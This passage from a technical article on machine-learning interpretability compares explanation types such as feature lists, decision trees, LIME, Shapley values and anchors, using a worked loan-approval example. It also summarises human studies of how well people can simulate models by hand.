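Their theorem supports a weaker conclusion than this. *C(y|x)* is never much greater than the length of the output, because a program can simply contain the output. For a model that answers yes or no, it is a small constant, so the inequality rules out nothing. For a chat model that writes one-page answers, the inequality implies at most that an explanation must be about a page long, which people can read. An explanation that accounts for thousands of different answers may need to be far longer, but that follows from results about whole records of behaviour, such as the one in *Verifiable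 Explanations Cannot Be Much Smaller Than the Behavior They Explain*. Suzuki and Wang also acknowledge that nobody can compute the complexity of a realistic environment. They infer that it is high from the poor quality of text generation before large language models, and call this a hypothesis.

### Time, errors and partial coverage

All three results concern the length of an explanation, not the time a person needs to compute an output from it. For the model with 20 yes/no inputs, a table of all 1,048,576 input combinations and their outputs would fill about 21,000 pages at 50 rows per page. If the outputs have no pattern, no exact explanation can be much shorter than the column of outputs. A reader could still find any row with about 20 comparisons by opening the sorted table in the middle and repeatedly halving the part that remains.

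This is a problem for Suzuki and Wang's assumption that no very long explanation can be interpretable. They acknowledge that a long explanation might be regular, like "01" repeated a million times, but answer that a regular explanation always has a short equivalent. The table is long and irregular, yet a person can use it to compute any output. Their assumption is reasonable if interpretability means grasping the model as a whole, but strict simulability on one input at a time does not require that.

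A short explanation may satisfy the length bounds and still be useless to a person. *K(f)* is the length of the shortest program and doesn't depend on how long the program runs, so the shortest program may be much slower than a longer one. Suzuki and Wang leave limits on time to future work. They point out that language models and image generators use the same parameters many times for each output, so the number of computations is even larger than the number of parameters.

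The bounds also apply only to exact explanations, and allowing small errors can make an explanation much shorter. Suppose a lender's model has 101 yes/no inputs and approves applicants who have a high income and meet at least 35 of 100 other conditions. If applicants are spread evenly over all possible inputs, the rule "if high income, approve" is wrong for fewer than one in a thousand of the applicants it covers. A rule that guarantees approval has to name high income and 35 of the other conditions. *Provably efficient succinct and precise explanations* (2021) states that such gaps are common and easy to construct. *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) reports that sets of features that guarantee an output can be far too large for people to understand. Researchers have responded by using sets that allow a small, stated probability of a different output.

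An approximate explanation is worthwhile only if the reader can accept its errors. Suppose four rules match a model with 20 binary inputs on 90% of the possible input combinations. Making the rules exact requires a list of corrections for the other 104,858 combinations. If these exceptions have no pattern, even the best code needs about 490,000 bits for the list, far more than the rules need. If the exceptions are all the applicants with one particular combination of features, a single extra rule corrects them. As *Verifiable Explanations Cannot Be Much Smaller Than the Behavior They Explain* states, approximation saves length only when the set of disagreements is itself simple.

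Explanations that cover only some inputs have to meet a similar condition. Rao shows that, at any given length, the best local explanations have on average no more error than the best global one, since a function that is accurate everywhere is also accurate near each input. This doesn't show how much shorter a local explanation can be. For example, a linear formula that holds only "near" one applicant is short partly because it doesn't define "near". If the definition is complicated, including it may remove most of the saving in length.

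### When size is a fair guide

Compactness is still a fair proxy for simulability among explanations of the same form. A linear formula with five weights takes less work to compute than one with 50, and if every rule has one condition, a shorter rule list needs fewer tests at most. For trees, depth is a better measure than the number of nodes because it limits the length of every path. These comparisons are fairest when the inputs are equally familiar to the reader and the arithmetic is equally hard.

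The explanations being compared must also have similar fidelity, because the shortest possible rule list contains only a default, such as "refuse everyone", which gives every applicant the same answer.

The measure can mislead even among explanations of the same form if a training method tries to minimise it. Dembinsky and colleagues warn that a score may stop being a reliable test of explanations once a method optimises for it. For example, a method that minimises the number of rules could produce three rules with ten conditions each instead of ten rules with one condition each, which would give the reader more to check.

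Sizes are much harder to compare between explanations of different forms. The feature list "payments, income, debt" has three features, the loan rule list has three rules and the points formula has three weights, so by these counts they are all the same size. An applicant can compute the decision from the rule list or the complete formula, but not from the feature list.

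## Why a short feature list fails and a shallow decision tree passes

The argument that an applicant can compute the decision from the loan tree, but not from the feature list "payments, income, debt", has four steps:

1. To compute an output, a reader needs to know which inputs are relevant and how to combine their values.
2. A feature list identifies the relevant inputs but gives no procedure for combining them.
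3. A decision tree identifies the inputs and also gives the procedure: which test to make first, which to make next, and what to answer at each leaf.
4. A reader can therefore compute the output from the tree but not from the list.

Nobody can simulate a model's prediction from a list of the features that matter alone. *Beyond Sparsity* (Wu, Hughes and colleagues, 2017) raises this objection to two earlier ways of training neural networks that expose such features. One highlights the words in a text that justify a prediction, and the other discourages the network from relying on features marked as less relevant. A longer version of the work, *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2019), distinguishes explanation, which may only describe features, from simulation, which requires "both features and a procedure for translating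 them into output". It makes the same objection to heatmaps, which mark the parts of an input that were relevant to the output.

Subhash and colleagues, who also count trees and formulas as explanations, describe a common workaround for attributions: keep the listed features, reset all the others to baseline values, and run the model on the result. This produces an output, but it requires running the model, so it doesn't help an applicant who has only the list.

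The second step has a small exception when a yes/no model uses a single yes/no input. Only two functions are then possible, and one known decision shows which is right. With two inputs, ten functions are possible.

### Counting the models that fit the list

The loan model refuses an applicant, called the late payer below, who has missed a payment but has a high income and low debt. Someone with only the feature list has to work out that decision from whatever the list rules out.

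As before, the list fits 218 of the 2⁸ = 256 possible functions. The count leaves out every function that ignores an input. Sixteen functions ignore any given input, four ignore any given pair, and two ignore all three, so the number that remain is

```
256 − (3 × 16) + (3 × 4) − 2 = 218
```

which agrees with OEIS's *A000371*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of integer sequences. Exactly half of the 218 functions approve the late payer, because reversing every output of a function that uses all three inputs gives another such function. The same is true for every other kind of applicant, so the list alone says nothing about anyone's decision.

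Suppose the reader also knows that each input always pushes the decision in the same direction, but not which direction. Biswas and Sarkar (2023), in *Counting unate and balanced monotone Boolean functions*, prove that for *n* inputs there are 2ⁿ times as many such functions as when the directions are known. For three inputs, that is 8 × 9 = 72 functions, and again half of them approve the late payer.

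If the reader also knows that a clean payment record, a high income and low debt can only help, nine functions remain. OEIS's *A006126* lists them in abstract form, and the table below translates them into lending policies. The table also gives each input an importance score, which is the share of the four settings of the other two inputs in which flipping that input changes the output.

| The model approves applicants with | Scores for payments, income, debt | Late payer |
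|---|---|---|
| all three favourable facts | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | refuse |
| at least two of the three | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | approve |
| at least one of the three | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | approve |
| no missed payment and (high income or low debt) | 3/4, 1/4, 1/4 | refuse |
| no missed payment or (high income and low debt) | 3/4, 1/4, 1/4 | approve |
| high income and (no missed payment or low debt) | 1/4, 3/4, 1/4 | approve |
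| high income or (no missed payment and low debt) | 1/4, 3/4, 1/4 | approve |
| low debt and (no missed payment or high income) | 1/4, 1/4, 3/4 | approve |
| low debt or (no missed payment and high income) | 1/4, 1/4, 3/4 | approve |

The loan model is the function in the fourth row. Seven of the nine functions approve the late payer, so a reader who considered them equally likely would wrongly guess "approve". Only two of the nine have the importance scores 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4. They differ only in that "and" and "or" are swapped, but one approves the late payer and the other refuses. A reader with the feature list, the directions and the exact importance scores therefore still can't compute the decision. With the tree, the reader only has to answer the first test, "missed payment?", because its "yes" branch leads straight to "refuse".

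The two remaining functions disagree about only one other kind of applicant, the one from earlier examples with no missed payment, no high income and high debt. A reader who knew that the lender had refused this applicant could rule out the wrong function. But the reader would then need a past decision as well as the list and the scores, and one decision is enough only because the model is so small. With five inputs, more than four billion functions use every input, and 6,894 remain even when the reader knows the direction of each input's effect.

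In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) turn this kind of counting into a general definition. They start with the functions a reader considers possible and keep those that give the known output for the explained input. From these, they keep only the functions that would receive the same explanation. They call the explanation informative if the second group can produce fewer patterns of outputs than the first on a random sample of inputs. Their theorems cover several explanation types between a bare list and a tree.

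### Between a list and a tree

Suppose the lender explains in several ways why it refused the indebted applicant, and a reader uses each explanation to try to predict the decision for the late payer.

**Linear weights.** A reader with the complete points formula can compute every output. If the lender publishes only the weights (2 for a high income, −2 for high debt and −4 for a missed payment), the reader can still add them up. The indebted applicant, who was refused, and the late payer both total −2, so the model must refuse the late payer too. It must also refuse anyone with a lower total. To work out the decisions for higher totals, the reader needs one more number, the difference between the approval threshold and the starting points.

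The reader could recover the starting points by subtraction if the lender also disclosed an applicant's exact score. Günther and colleagues prove more generally that the weights and one exact output of a linear function determine its output for every input. But the reader has to know that the function is linear. If it can have wiggles too small to affect its large-scale behaviour, its slope at one point is uninformative, because a wiggle can produce any slope there.

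LIME runs the model on altered copies of an input and fits a linear formula to the results, giving closer copies more weight. Suppose the lender fits such a formula using only the indebted applicant and the three kinds of applicant who differ from that one in a single fact. The formula that fits exactly gives one point for a high income, one point for low debt and nothing for a missed payment, with approval at one point or more. It is right for all four kinds. But the late payer gets two points, so the formula gives "approve", which is wrong. It is also wrong for two of the three remaining kinds.

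Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who invented LIME, recognised this problem in *Anchors* (2018). They give the example of a film review that contains "not bad", where LIME assigns "not" a positive influence. A reader might wrongly assume that "not" is also positive in "not good". They add that a LIME explanation doesn't show how accurate it is, even within its own region. To complete a LIME explanation, the lender would have to state the constant, the threshold, the region where the formula applies and its error rate there. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) likewise lists the choice of neighbourhood among the assumptions that researchers should report with an attribution.

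**Shapley values** start from the model's average output and fix the inputs at the applicant's values one at a time. An input's Shapley value is the change it causes, averaged over every possible order. If approval counts as 1, refusal as 0, and all eight kinds of applicant are equally common, the average output is 9/24. The indebted applicant's clean payment record gets 5/24, and the low income and high debt get −7/24 each. Adding these to the average gives (9 + 5 − 7 − 7)/24 = 0, the refusal the applicant already knew about. The values divide up a known output and don't show how to compute the late payer's output.

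Two models can also give one applicant the same Shapley values but disagree on most others. Suppose one lender approves anyone with at least two of the three favourable facts, and another approves anyone with an odd number of them. Both approve half of all kinds of applicant, and both approve someone with all three facts, so by symmetry each of that applicant's facts gets a Shapley value of 1/6 under either model. The late payer, who has two of the facts, is approved by the first lender and refused by the second. The loan model is easier to identify, since it is the only one of the 256 functions that fits the indebted applicant's values and refusal. But a reader would have to work through the other candidates to discover this, and the explanation gives no procedure for doing so.

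*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) covers SHAP, the usual software version of Shapley values, and other methods that share two of its mathematical properties. It proves that if the class of models is moderately rich, models with the same attribution can behave in arbitrarily different ways near the explained input. A positive value doesn't imply that increasing the feature increases the output, and a value of zero doesn't imply that changing the feature has no effect. If a model's output is the sum of a constant and a separate effect for each input, a reader could compute it from the constant and a graph of each effect. Otherwise the reader also needs to know how the inputs interact.

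An anchor is an if-then rule that fixes a model's output, at least with high probability, whatever the other inputs are. For the indebted applicant, "if no high income and high debt, refuse" is a perfect anchor. It also covers people who meet both conditions and have also missed a payment, but it doesn't apply to the late payer, who has a high income.

Ribeiro and colleagues computed anchors for a model of 400 trees that predicts whether loans on the Lending Club website will turn out badly. One rule predicts a bad loan if the borrower's FICO score, an American credit rating, is 649 or lower. Another predicts a good loan for scores from 649 to 699 and amounts between $5,400 and $10,000. A reader can apply either in seconds, but neither covers a borrower with a score of 680 who wants $20,000. More anchors would fill such gaps. A set that covered every input and had an order for settling conflicts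 would be a rule list. But in their earlier paper, Ribeiro and colleagues found that just two anchors covered 65% of inputs for a model that predicts incomes and 81% for one that predicts hospital readmissions.

The lender could give the indebted applicant a counterfactual example, such as "We would have approved you if your debt had been low." This reveals the output for one more kind of applicant, but not for the late payer. With numerical inputs it can reveal even less, because the model might refuse someone whose debt differs from the example's by one dollar. Günther and colleagues show that a counterfactual example is much more useful if it is guaranteed to be the closest input to the applicant's with a different output, since every closer input must then get the original output. They note that practical methods search heuristically and can't guarantee this. Stating a region where the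 new output holds would also help, and would turn the example into a rule.

The table ranks these explanations by the number of applicant types, out of eight, whose decisions a reader can work out. Each count starts at one because the reader already knows that the indebted applicant was refused.

| Explanation of the refusal | Decisions settled | Answer for the late payer |
|---|---|---|
| Feature list | 1 | none |
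| Shapley values | 1 | none |
| One counterfactual example | 2 | none |
| One perfect anchor | 2 | none |
| LIME formula with its region stated | 4 | none |
| LIME formula without its region | unclear | approve (wrong) |
| All the weights, without the constant | 5 | refuse |
| Complete points formula, rule list or tree | 8 | refuse |

The ranking of explanations between these two extremes depends on the case. For example, the anchor "if missed payment, refuse" would be enough to work out four of the decisions. But a reader can always tell which inputs an anchor covers, whereas a LIME formula given without the region where it applies produces an answer for everyone, whether or not that answer is correct.

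### Readers who fill the gap themselves

One objection is that people always bring background knowledge to a feature list. Anyone who has borrowed money knows that missed payments count against an applicant, and can tell whether the listed features help or hurt without being told. An experienced loan officer may also know that lenders often treat a missed payment as disqualifying, and so correctly predict from the list that the late payer will be refused.

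The objection is right about prediction. Counting functions treats them all as equally plausible, but real readers don't, so the count shows what a reader can deduce from a list, not how often people would guess correctly. A list can therefore have some predictive simulability without any strict simulability. However, another reader's background knowledge could just as easily suggest that a high income makes up for one missed payment, and the list doesn't show which reader is right.

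Günther and colleagues include background knowledge in their definition, as the set of functions the reader considers possible. If that set includes decision trees of any depth, then Shapley values, ordinary counterfactual examples and anchors that allow some errors are all uninformative. Such trees can match the explanation and still give any set of outputs on a finite sample of other inputs. Adding finitely many explanations of the same kind doesn't help, provided the anchors don't overlap. If the reader knows that the tree's depth is below some limit, all three become informative.

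This standard is strict because it counts only what the reader can rule out with certainty. An anchor that holds for 95% of the inputs it covers therefore counts as uninformative about deep trees, even though someone who applies it to typical inputs will be right about 95% of the time. Günther and colleagues leave such probabilistic reasoning to future work. The standard is also lenient, since an explanation passes if it restricts the model's behaviour even slightly. Günther and colleagues stress that passing does not make an explanation useful.

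Their results support the objection only in part. Background knowledge can make an incomplete explanation informative, but people must know that the model is simple. A lender who can truthfully tell applicants that the model is a shallow tree could give them the tree instead of an incomplete explanation.

### Lists that only have to name an input

A feature list can also be useful to someone who doesn't want to compute outputs. An auditor checking whether a lender's model uses race needs only the names of the inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues give a similar example with anchors for a model that predicts whether people released from prison will be rearrested. One anchor predicts rearrest for unmarried black men with one to five prior offences whose crime was not against property. The researchers conclude that using the model for bail decisions would be unfair because race and gender feature so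 prominently, and a reader can share that concern without simulating the model.

The argument about procedures doesn't count against this use, but the list still has to be correct. A list is also better at showing that a model uses an input than at showing that it doesn't. Under the most common definition, an input that the model never uses has a Shapley value of exactly zero, so a nonzero value, if computed exactly, shows that the model uses the input somewhere. But an input that does affect the output can also have a value of zero. A short list is even weaker evidence that the model doesn't use a forbidden input, because the input may have ranked too low to appear.

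Bilodeau and colleagues tested a related task on neural networks trained on eight standard datasets. They changed one feature of an input slightly, measured how much the output varied, and checked whether the size of the feature's attribution predicted a large effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, another popular method, did little better than random guessing. Simpler methods, including LIME, sometimes did better on tables of data, but no method did much better than chance on images. A feature's absence from a list is therefore poor evidence that the feature is harmless. However, the test covered only small changes near one input, so it doesn't show that attributions would miss a feature such as race that affects decisions throughout a dataset. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model many times with the feature changed, and an auditor with access to the model can answer the question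 directly this way.

### When a tree fails too

A tree always states a procedure, but it can fail the other conditions for strict simulability. The most obvious problem is length. Wu and colleagues measure this by average path length, the mean number of yes/no tests a tree applies to an input before it gives an answer. In the loan tree, four kinds of applicant need one test, two need two and two need three, so the average is 1.75 if all kinds are equally common. Wu and colleagues prefer this measure to the total number of nodes, which might penalise an accurate tree that has short paths for most inputs and longer ones only for a few outliers. A low average can still hide those outliers, and it does little to help an applicant whose own path has 30 tests.

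A second problem is that an explanation may use inputs the reader can't obtain. In the film-review example, the model converts each sentence into numbers that mean nothing to people. A tree that tested whether the 40th number was above 0.2 would be short and exact, but someone who had only the sentence couldn't carry out that test. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore write their rules in terms of the words in the sentence. Readers can apply these rules, but because the model works with the numbers, the researchers have to estimate from samples how often each rule matches the model's output.

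The third problem is low fidelity. Suppose the lender's real model is a neural network that approves applicants who have either no missed payment or both a high income and low debt, and a post-hoc method produced the loan tree to explain it. The tree agrees with the network on six of the eight kinds of applicant, but is wrong about the late payer and the indebted applicant, both of whom the network approves. Wu and colleagues point out that ordinary training doesn't favour neural networks that are easy to imitate, so they change the training instead of only fitting a tree afterwards.

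Even an inaccurate tree has an advantage over a list because a single decision can prove it wrong. If the network approves a late payer with a high income and low debt whom the tree would reject, anyone who has the tree can see that it doesn't match the network. The list "payments, income, debt" is compatible with either decision.

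## How much of a model people can compute by hand

A reader following a decision tree can misread a test or take the wrong branch. Researchers have measured how often people make such mistakes by giving them a whole model and asking them to compute its output. The explanation here is the model itself, so its fidelity is perfect and any wrong answer is the reader's mistake.

### Trees, weighted sums and a small network

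Slack and colleagues recruited 1,000 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person received a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network, in random order. For each model, they answered one yes/no question about its output on a given input and another about its output after one value in that input had changed. The analysis covers the 930 people who solved a simple addition problem and said at the end that they had made a full effort.

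The researchers trained the models on invented data with two, three or five numerical inputs. They had also planned to test ten inputs, but dropped this because the pilot studies took people too long. Participants traced the tree as a flowchart and filled in worksheets for the other two models. For half of the inputs the right answer was "yes", and half of the changes reversed the output. Random guessing would therefore score 50% on either question, as would assuming that the change made no difference.

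| Model | Correct on the given input | Correct on the changed input | Correct on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 717 (77%) | 719 (77%) | 594 (64%) |
| Logistic regression | 592 (64%) | 579 (62%) | 425 (46%) |
| Small neural network | 556 (60%) | 499 (54%) | 337 (36%) |

People did significantly better with trees than with the other two models on both questions. They did significantly better with logistic regression than with the network only on the changed input. Their 54% with the network on that question was not significantly better than chance after a strict correction for the 28 statistical tests the researchers considered. Without the correction, the p-value would be about 0.03 instead of 0.78, so the result is better read as weak evidence that people have a slight ability to do this than as proof that they have none.

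The percentages overstate how many people carried out the procedure, because random guesses are right half the time. If everyone who failed to compute the output guessed at random, about 54% of participants computed the tree's output on the given input, 27% the logistic regression's and 20% the network's. These estimates are rough, since someone can make an arithmetic mistake and still be on the correct side of the threshold. But they suggest that most participants could not complete a weighted sum of at most five inputs, even with a worksheet that listed every step.

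Part of the trees' advantage may come from how the researchers presented the models. The tree required only comparisons, while the worksheets required multiplying negative numbers by decimals. The logistic regression worksheet also ended with an exponential formula that wasn't needed to get the answer. Slack and colleagues suspect that some people didn't understand the worksheets. The advantage may also depend on the data. In *Rules or Weights?*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) gave 340 people trees or weights fitted to a small neural network. Weights helped more with one dataset and trees with the other.

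When answering about the changed input, participants could see their earlier worksheet but had no blank boxes for a new calculation. They spent much less time on this question, and Slack and colleagues infer that they reasoned about the change instead of starting again. This is easy with a weighted sum, because changing one input moves the total by the change times the weight. In a network, the change passes through several hidden units, any of which may switch on or off. That probably explains why accuracy fell noticeably only for the network.

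### Counting operations

To compare models of different types, Slack and colleagues counted the elementary operations that a computer performs to get the output for one input. Each test in a tree takes three operations: looking up a value, checking whether the current node is a leaf, and choosing a branch. The leaf at the end adds two more, so

```
operations = 3 × depth of the leaf + 2
```

which accounts for the 17 and 32 operations in their example tree, at depths five and ten.

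People took longer as the number of operations rose. Slack and colleagues say in their abstract that accuracy also falls, but their results show this clearly only for trees. The logistic regressions and networks covered narrower ranges of operations, and the two ranges didn't overlap, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more operations from the effect of using a network. Some participants spent more than 30 minutes on a network, and people consistently failed on the largest ones. Slack and colleagues suggest that people may struggle beyond about 100 operations, but only networks were that large, so the difficulty could come from the type of model.

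The operation count also measures human work imperfectly. People don't stop at every box in a flowchart to check whether it is a leaf, and they take much longer to multiply −85 by −2.42 than to look up a value, although each counts as one operation. The count is therefore more informative for comparing two trees than for comparing a tree with a formula.

### Trained readers and small trees

People have scored higher than 77% on trees. In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) gave 30 classification questions to 69 people with a background in computing, from students to data-mining researchers. Their answers were right 97.6% of the time and took 18 seconds on average. The trees had at most 11 leaves, dealt with a familiar subject and used meaningful names. The two studies differ in too many ways to tell how much of the gap is due to training.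 Training did have some effect within the second study, where students made about three times as many errors as data-mining experts.

Piltaver and colleagues also varied the length of the path people had to follow through a tree to answer a question, while keeping the number of leaves and the number of branches per test the same. A longer path significantly increased answer time in 13 of 18 comparisons but had no effect on accuracy. Adding leaves elsewhere in the tree mattered less, and only when the question wasn't trivial. But when participants rated how easy 11 trees were to comprehend, their average ratings had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of leaves and only 0.57 with depth.

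The time people needed to compute one output thus depended mainly on the path, while their impression of the tree depended on its total size. This supports Lipton's suggestion that simulability has two subtypes. Asking people how comprehensible a tree looks is therefore a poor way to find out how quickly they can use it.

The format of a model can also matter. In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011), Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues asked business students to classify cases, check statements against a model and judge whether two models were equivalent. According to Piltaver and colleagues, the results favoured decision tables in which exactly one entry matches each case, like the table of eight kinds of loan applicant. The students had no experience with any of the formats, so people who read trees regularly might do better with trees.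 A complete table doubles in length with each added yes/no input, so its advantage can't extend to models with many inputs.

### Which kinds of complexity cost time

A decision set is a collection of if-then rules without an order, so the reader looks for the rule that applies instead of working down from the top. Two overlapping teams used decision sets to study what makes rules slow to apply, in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018) and *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019). They wrote the rules by hand. Each set described either the food preferences or the medical treatment of imaginary aliens, so participants couldn't rely on what they already knew. One line in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), a longer report on the second study,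 pairs the condition "calm or nodding and sunny" with the output "spices or vegetables and grains".

Narayanan and colleagues recruited 600 people and asked them only whether a recommended meal or medicine was consistent with the rules. Lage and colleagues recruited 900 and also asked them to produce a recommendation themselves, and to say whether changing one fact about the alien would change whether a given recommendation was consistent with the rules.

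Both teams varied three aspects of the rules:

- **Length.** The sets had between two and ten lines, with two or five terms in each output.
- **Intermediate concepts.** The sets used between one and five concepts such as "windy", which meant that the alien was checking the news or coughing. Some sets defined the name in a separate line, and others wrote the conditions out wherever they applied.
- **Repetition.** The facts about the alien appeared in the rules up to five times.

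The table gives the estimated change in answer time, in seconds, among people who answered correctly.

| Change to the decision set | 2018, food | 2018, medicine | 2019, food | 2019, medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | +3.8 | +3.3 | +1.0 | +1.2 |
| One more term in each output | +1.3 | +1.7 | +1.6 | +2.4 |
| One more intermediate concept | +8.4 | +4.6 | +5.9 | +6.0 |
| Concepts written out, not named | −15.3 | −11.8 | −7.9 | −13.0 |
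| One more repetition | +2.4 | +2.1 | +0.9 | +1.9 |

Only the two effects involving concepts were statistically significant in all four columns. People were 8 to 15 seconds faster when the conditions were written out in the rules, although both teams had expected named concepts to save time. A reader who sees the word "windy" has to find its definition and then return to the rule. In the 2019 study, each named concept appeared only twice after its definition, so naming it didn't shorten the rules by much. A concept that recurs twenty times might be worth naming, and Lage and colleagues recommend testing this.

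How much time an extra line adds is less certain. Going from two lines to ten added about 28 seconds in the 2018 study but only about 9 in the 2019 study. In the 2019 study, every input appeared three times however long the set was, which may have made the extra lines easier to skip. Length had a significant effect in only one of that study's two subject areas. This was food according to the paper's text, but the p-values in its table suggest it was medicine.

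These estimates can help designers decide what to penalise when they train a model. Lage and colleagues point out that researchers had concentrated on reducing overlap between rules, and therefore repetition, but repetition had no significant effect on how long people took in their study. They recommend paying more attention to length and new concepts. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018) use people's responses during training.

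Accuracy hardly depended on complexity. Lage and colleagues found no significant effect of any variation on accuracy. In the 2018 medical version, accuracy fell as the sets became longer but rose as they gained concepts, which is hard to explain unless difficult rules made people concentrate. Both teams had told participants to put accuracy before speed, so people probably took longer over harder rules. Someone with a fixed amount of time couldn't do that, and would leave more questions unanswered or get more wrong.

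Both teams also excluded people who failed the practice questions. The 2018 analysis kept 452 of 600 recruits and the 2019 analysis only 367 of 900. The steady accuracy therefore describes people who could already handle logical rules, working with rule sets of at most ten lines. The exclusions don't measure how many people are unable to follow rules, because some of those excluded were probably rushing to collect their payment.

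The type of question affected accuracy more than the rules did. Lage and colleagues found that people made more mistakes when answering questions about a changed fact than when working out a recommendation. Slack and colleagues found no such difference for decision trees, perhaps because their participants had already worked out the original output and needed only the new one. Lage and colleagues' participants had to work out the recommendation both before and after the change.

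### Simulating a model and making better decisions

An attorney checking a risk score needs to compute the output. Many other people who work with models can already see the output and have to decide whether to rely on it. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2018) tested whether models that are easy to simulate also help people make this decision. Their four experiments had 3,800 participants, who were recruited online and not chosen for expertise.

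Participants estimated the sale prices of apartments in New York City with the help of a linear model. One version of the model started from a constant and added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. The other kept those weights and used six more features, such as the maintenance fee and the distance from the subway. Some participants saw a clear model, with all its weights on the screen, and others saw only its predictions. The researchers chose apartments for which the two versions almost always gave the same price, rounded to the nearest $100,000, so any differences in people's behaviour had to come from how they presented the model.

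The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group without a model. The others practised on ten apartments, seeing the model's prediction and the actual price of each. For each of twelve new apartments, they then guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price.

People who saw the clear two-feature model guessed its predictions most accurately, as the researchers had expected. People who saw the clear eight-feature model guessed least accurately, worse even than people who saw no weights. The researchers had not registered this second result as a hypothesis and noticed it only after the experiment, but the same pattern appeared in their second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices divided by ten.

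A formula with eight weights is strictly simulable for anyone who does the multiplications. But the researchers asked people to guess, and those shown the eight weights apparently guessed worse than those who generalised from ten examples. By the predictive measure, showing the complete formula made the model less simulable. Two weights are much easier to absorb. In a pilot study, before seeing the model's predictions, people who had seen the two-feature formula gave price estimates closer to those predictions than other participants did.

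#### Following the model

On ordinary apartments, the model was more accurate than the participants, who would have done better on average by copying it. Estimates from people with the clear two-feature model were no closer to the model's predictions than estimates from people with the hidden eight-feature model, although one might expect people to follow a model more closely when they understand it. Participants in the first experiment said they were slightly more confident in the clear two-feature model, but this didn't affect their estimates.

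The third experiment, with 1,000 people, used another measure from research on advice:

```
weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|
```

Someone who first estimates $600,000, then sees a prediction of $1,000,000 and settles on $800,000 has moved halfway to the prediction, so their weight of advice is 0.5. Weight of advice also did not differ significantly between the clear two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature model. Labelling the hidden model "Human Expert" made no significant difference either.

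#### Correcting a large mistake

The researchers also included apartments that the model priced badly. The model overpriced the most unusual one, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms, because it adds $350,000 for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. In the first two experiments, people who saw a clear model stayed closer to this inflated price than people who saw a hidden one. For a less unusual apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the two groups did not differ significantly in how closely they followed the model's prediction.

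Clear models did not cause this harm in the third experiment. Participants had estimated every price before they learned about the model, so they may already have noticed the odd number of bathrooms. In the first two experiments, participants guessed the model's prediction before making their own estimate. Those with the clear two-feature model guessed well, so they wrote down a price that was too high, which may have influenced their own estimate. The displayed weights may also have distracted people with either clear model from the apartment itself.

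The fourth experiment tested the second explanation with 800 people and only the two-feature model. The researchers removed the step in which people guessed the prediction. Half of the participants saw a message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms in the two oddest apartments. Without the message, people who saw the weights stayed closer to the inflated prices, as before. Estimates improved when the message was shown, and the difference between clear and hidden models was no longer significant.

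The guessing step can't be the whole cause, because the harm appeared without it. The researchers' explanation is that the weights overloaded people with information, which fits the result, although they didn't measure attention directly. In practice, warning people about unusual cases also requires a way to recognise those cases. The researchers suggest training a second model to flag them, or asking people for their own estimate before showing them the prediction.

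Simulating a model tells a person what it will predict but not whether the prediction is right, and these participants saw every prediction anyway. The weights did contain useful information about the model's faults, since the researchers noticed the large value placed on bathrooms and used it to design the misleading apartments. A clear model may therefore help an analyst who is looking for faults in advance, even if it does not help someone pricing twelve apartments in a row.

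The experiments tested only one kind of model on one task. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also acknowledge that participants could see all eight features of every apartment, so a model that used only two may have seemed too crude to follow.

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) found a similar result with a different model and measure. In the study, 280 people predicted hourly bicycle rentals. The model available to them adds up a separate effect for each of six features, such as temperature and time of day, and half of the groups saw graphs of these effects. In four of the six groups, participants had to decide at the start whether to use the model. Seeing the graphs modestly increased the share who chose it, but the increase was not statistically significant. Letting people adjust each prediction by up to 50 bicycles did increase the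 share significantly. Only 180 people faced this choice, so the study could easily have missed a small benefit from the graphs.

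## Testing explanations of models too large to compute by hand

A neural network with millions of weights requires too many calculations for a person to do by hand. Researchers therefore test explanations of such networks for predictive simulability, by measuring how much the explanations improve people's predictions of the network's output.

### Two protocols and their baselines

In many current forward simulation experiments, a reader studies examples of the model's behaviour and then predicts its outputs on new inputs. For a lender's neural network, the reader might see the network's decisions on 16 past applicants, with an explanation of each decision, and then predict its decisions on 16 others. In counterfactual simulation, the reader sees one decision with its explanation and predicts the decision for the same applicant with some details changed.

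Both tests need a baseline in which people see the same examples, outputs and changes without the explanations. In the forward test, people can learn from the 16 decisions alone. In the counterfactual test, the original decision is a strong clue. If four out of five changes leave the decision the same, a person who always repeats it will be right 80% of the time.

### Hase and Bansal's experiment

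Hase and Bansal describe their 2020 experiment as the first to isolate the effect of explanations in this way. They tested five kinds:

- LIME, with the weights of five features, the constant and the predicted output.
- Anchors, the if-then rules that fix an output with high probability.
- Prototypes, which show the stored case most similar to the input and up to six features that contributed to the similarity.
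- Decision boundaries, which list small edits that lead from the input to one with the opposite output.
- A composite of the other four.

One task was to predict whether a neural network would classify excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative. The other used a network that predicts from census records whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Both networks were right slightly more than 80% of the time.

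The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Ten of them took part twice, the second time with a new task and a new kind of explanation. This produced 39 tests, about four for each combination of task and explanation, and 2,166 predictions in total.

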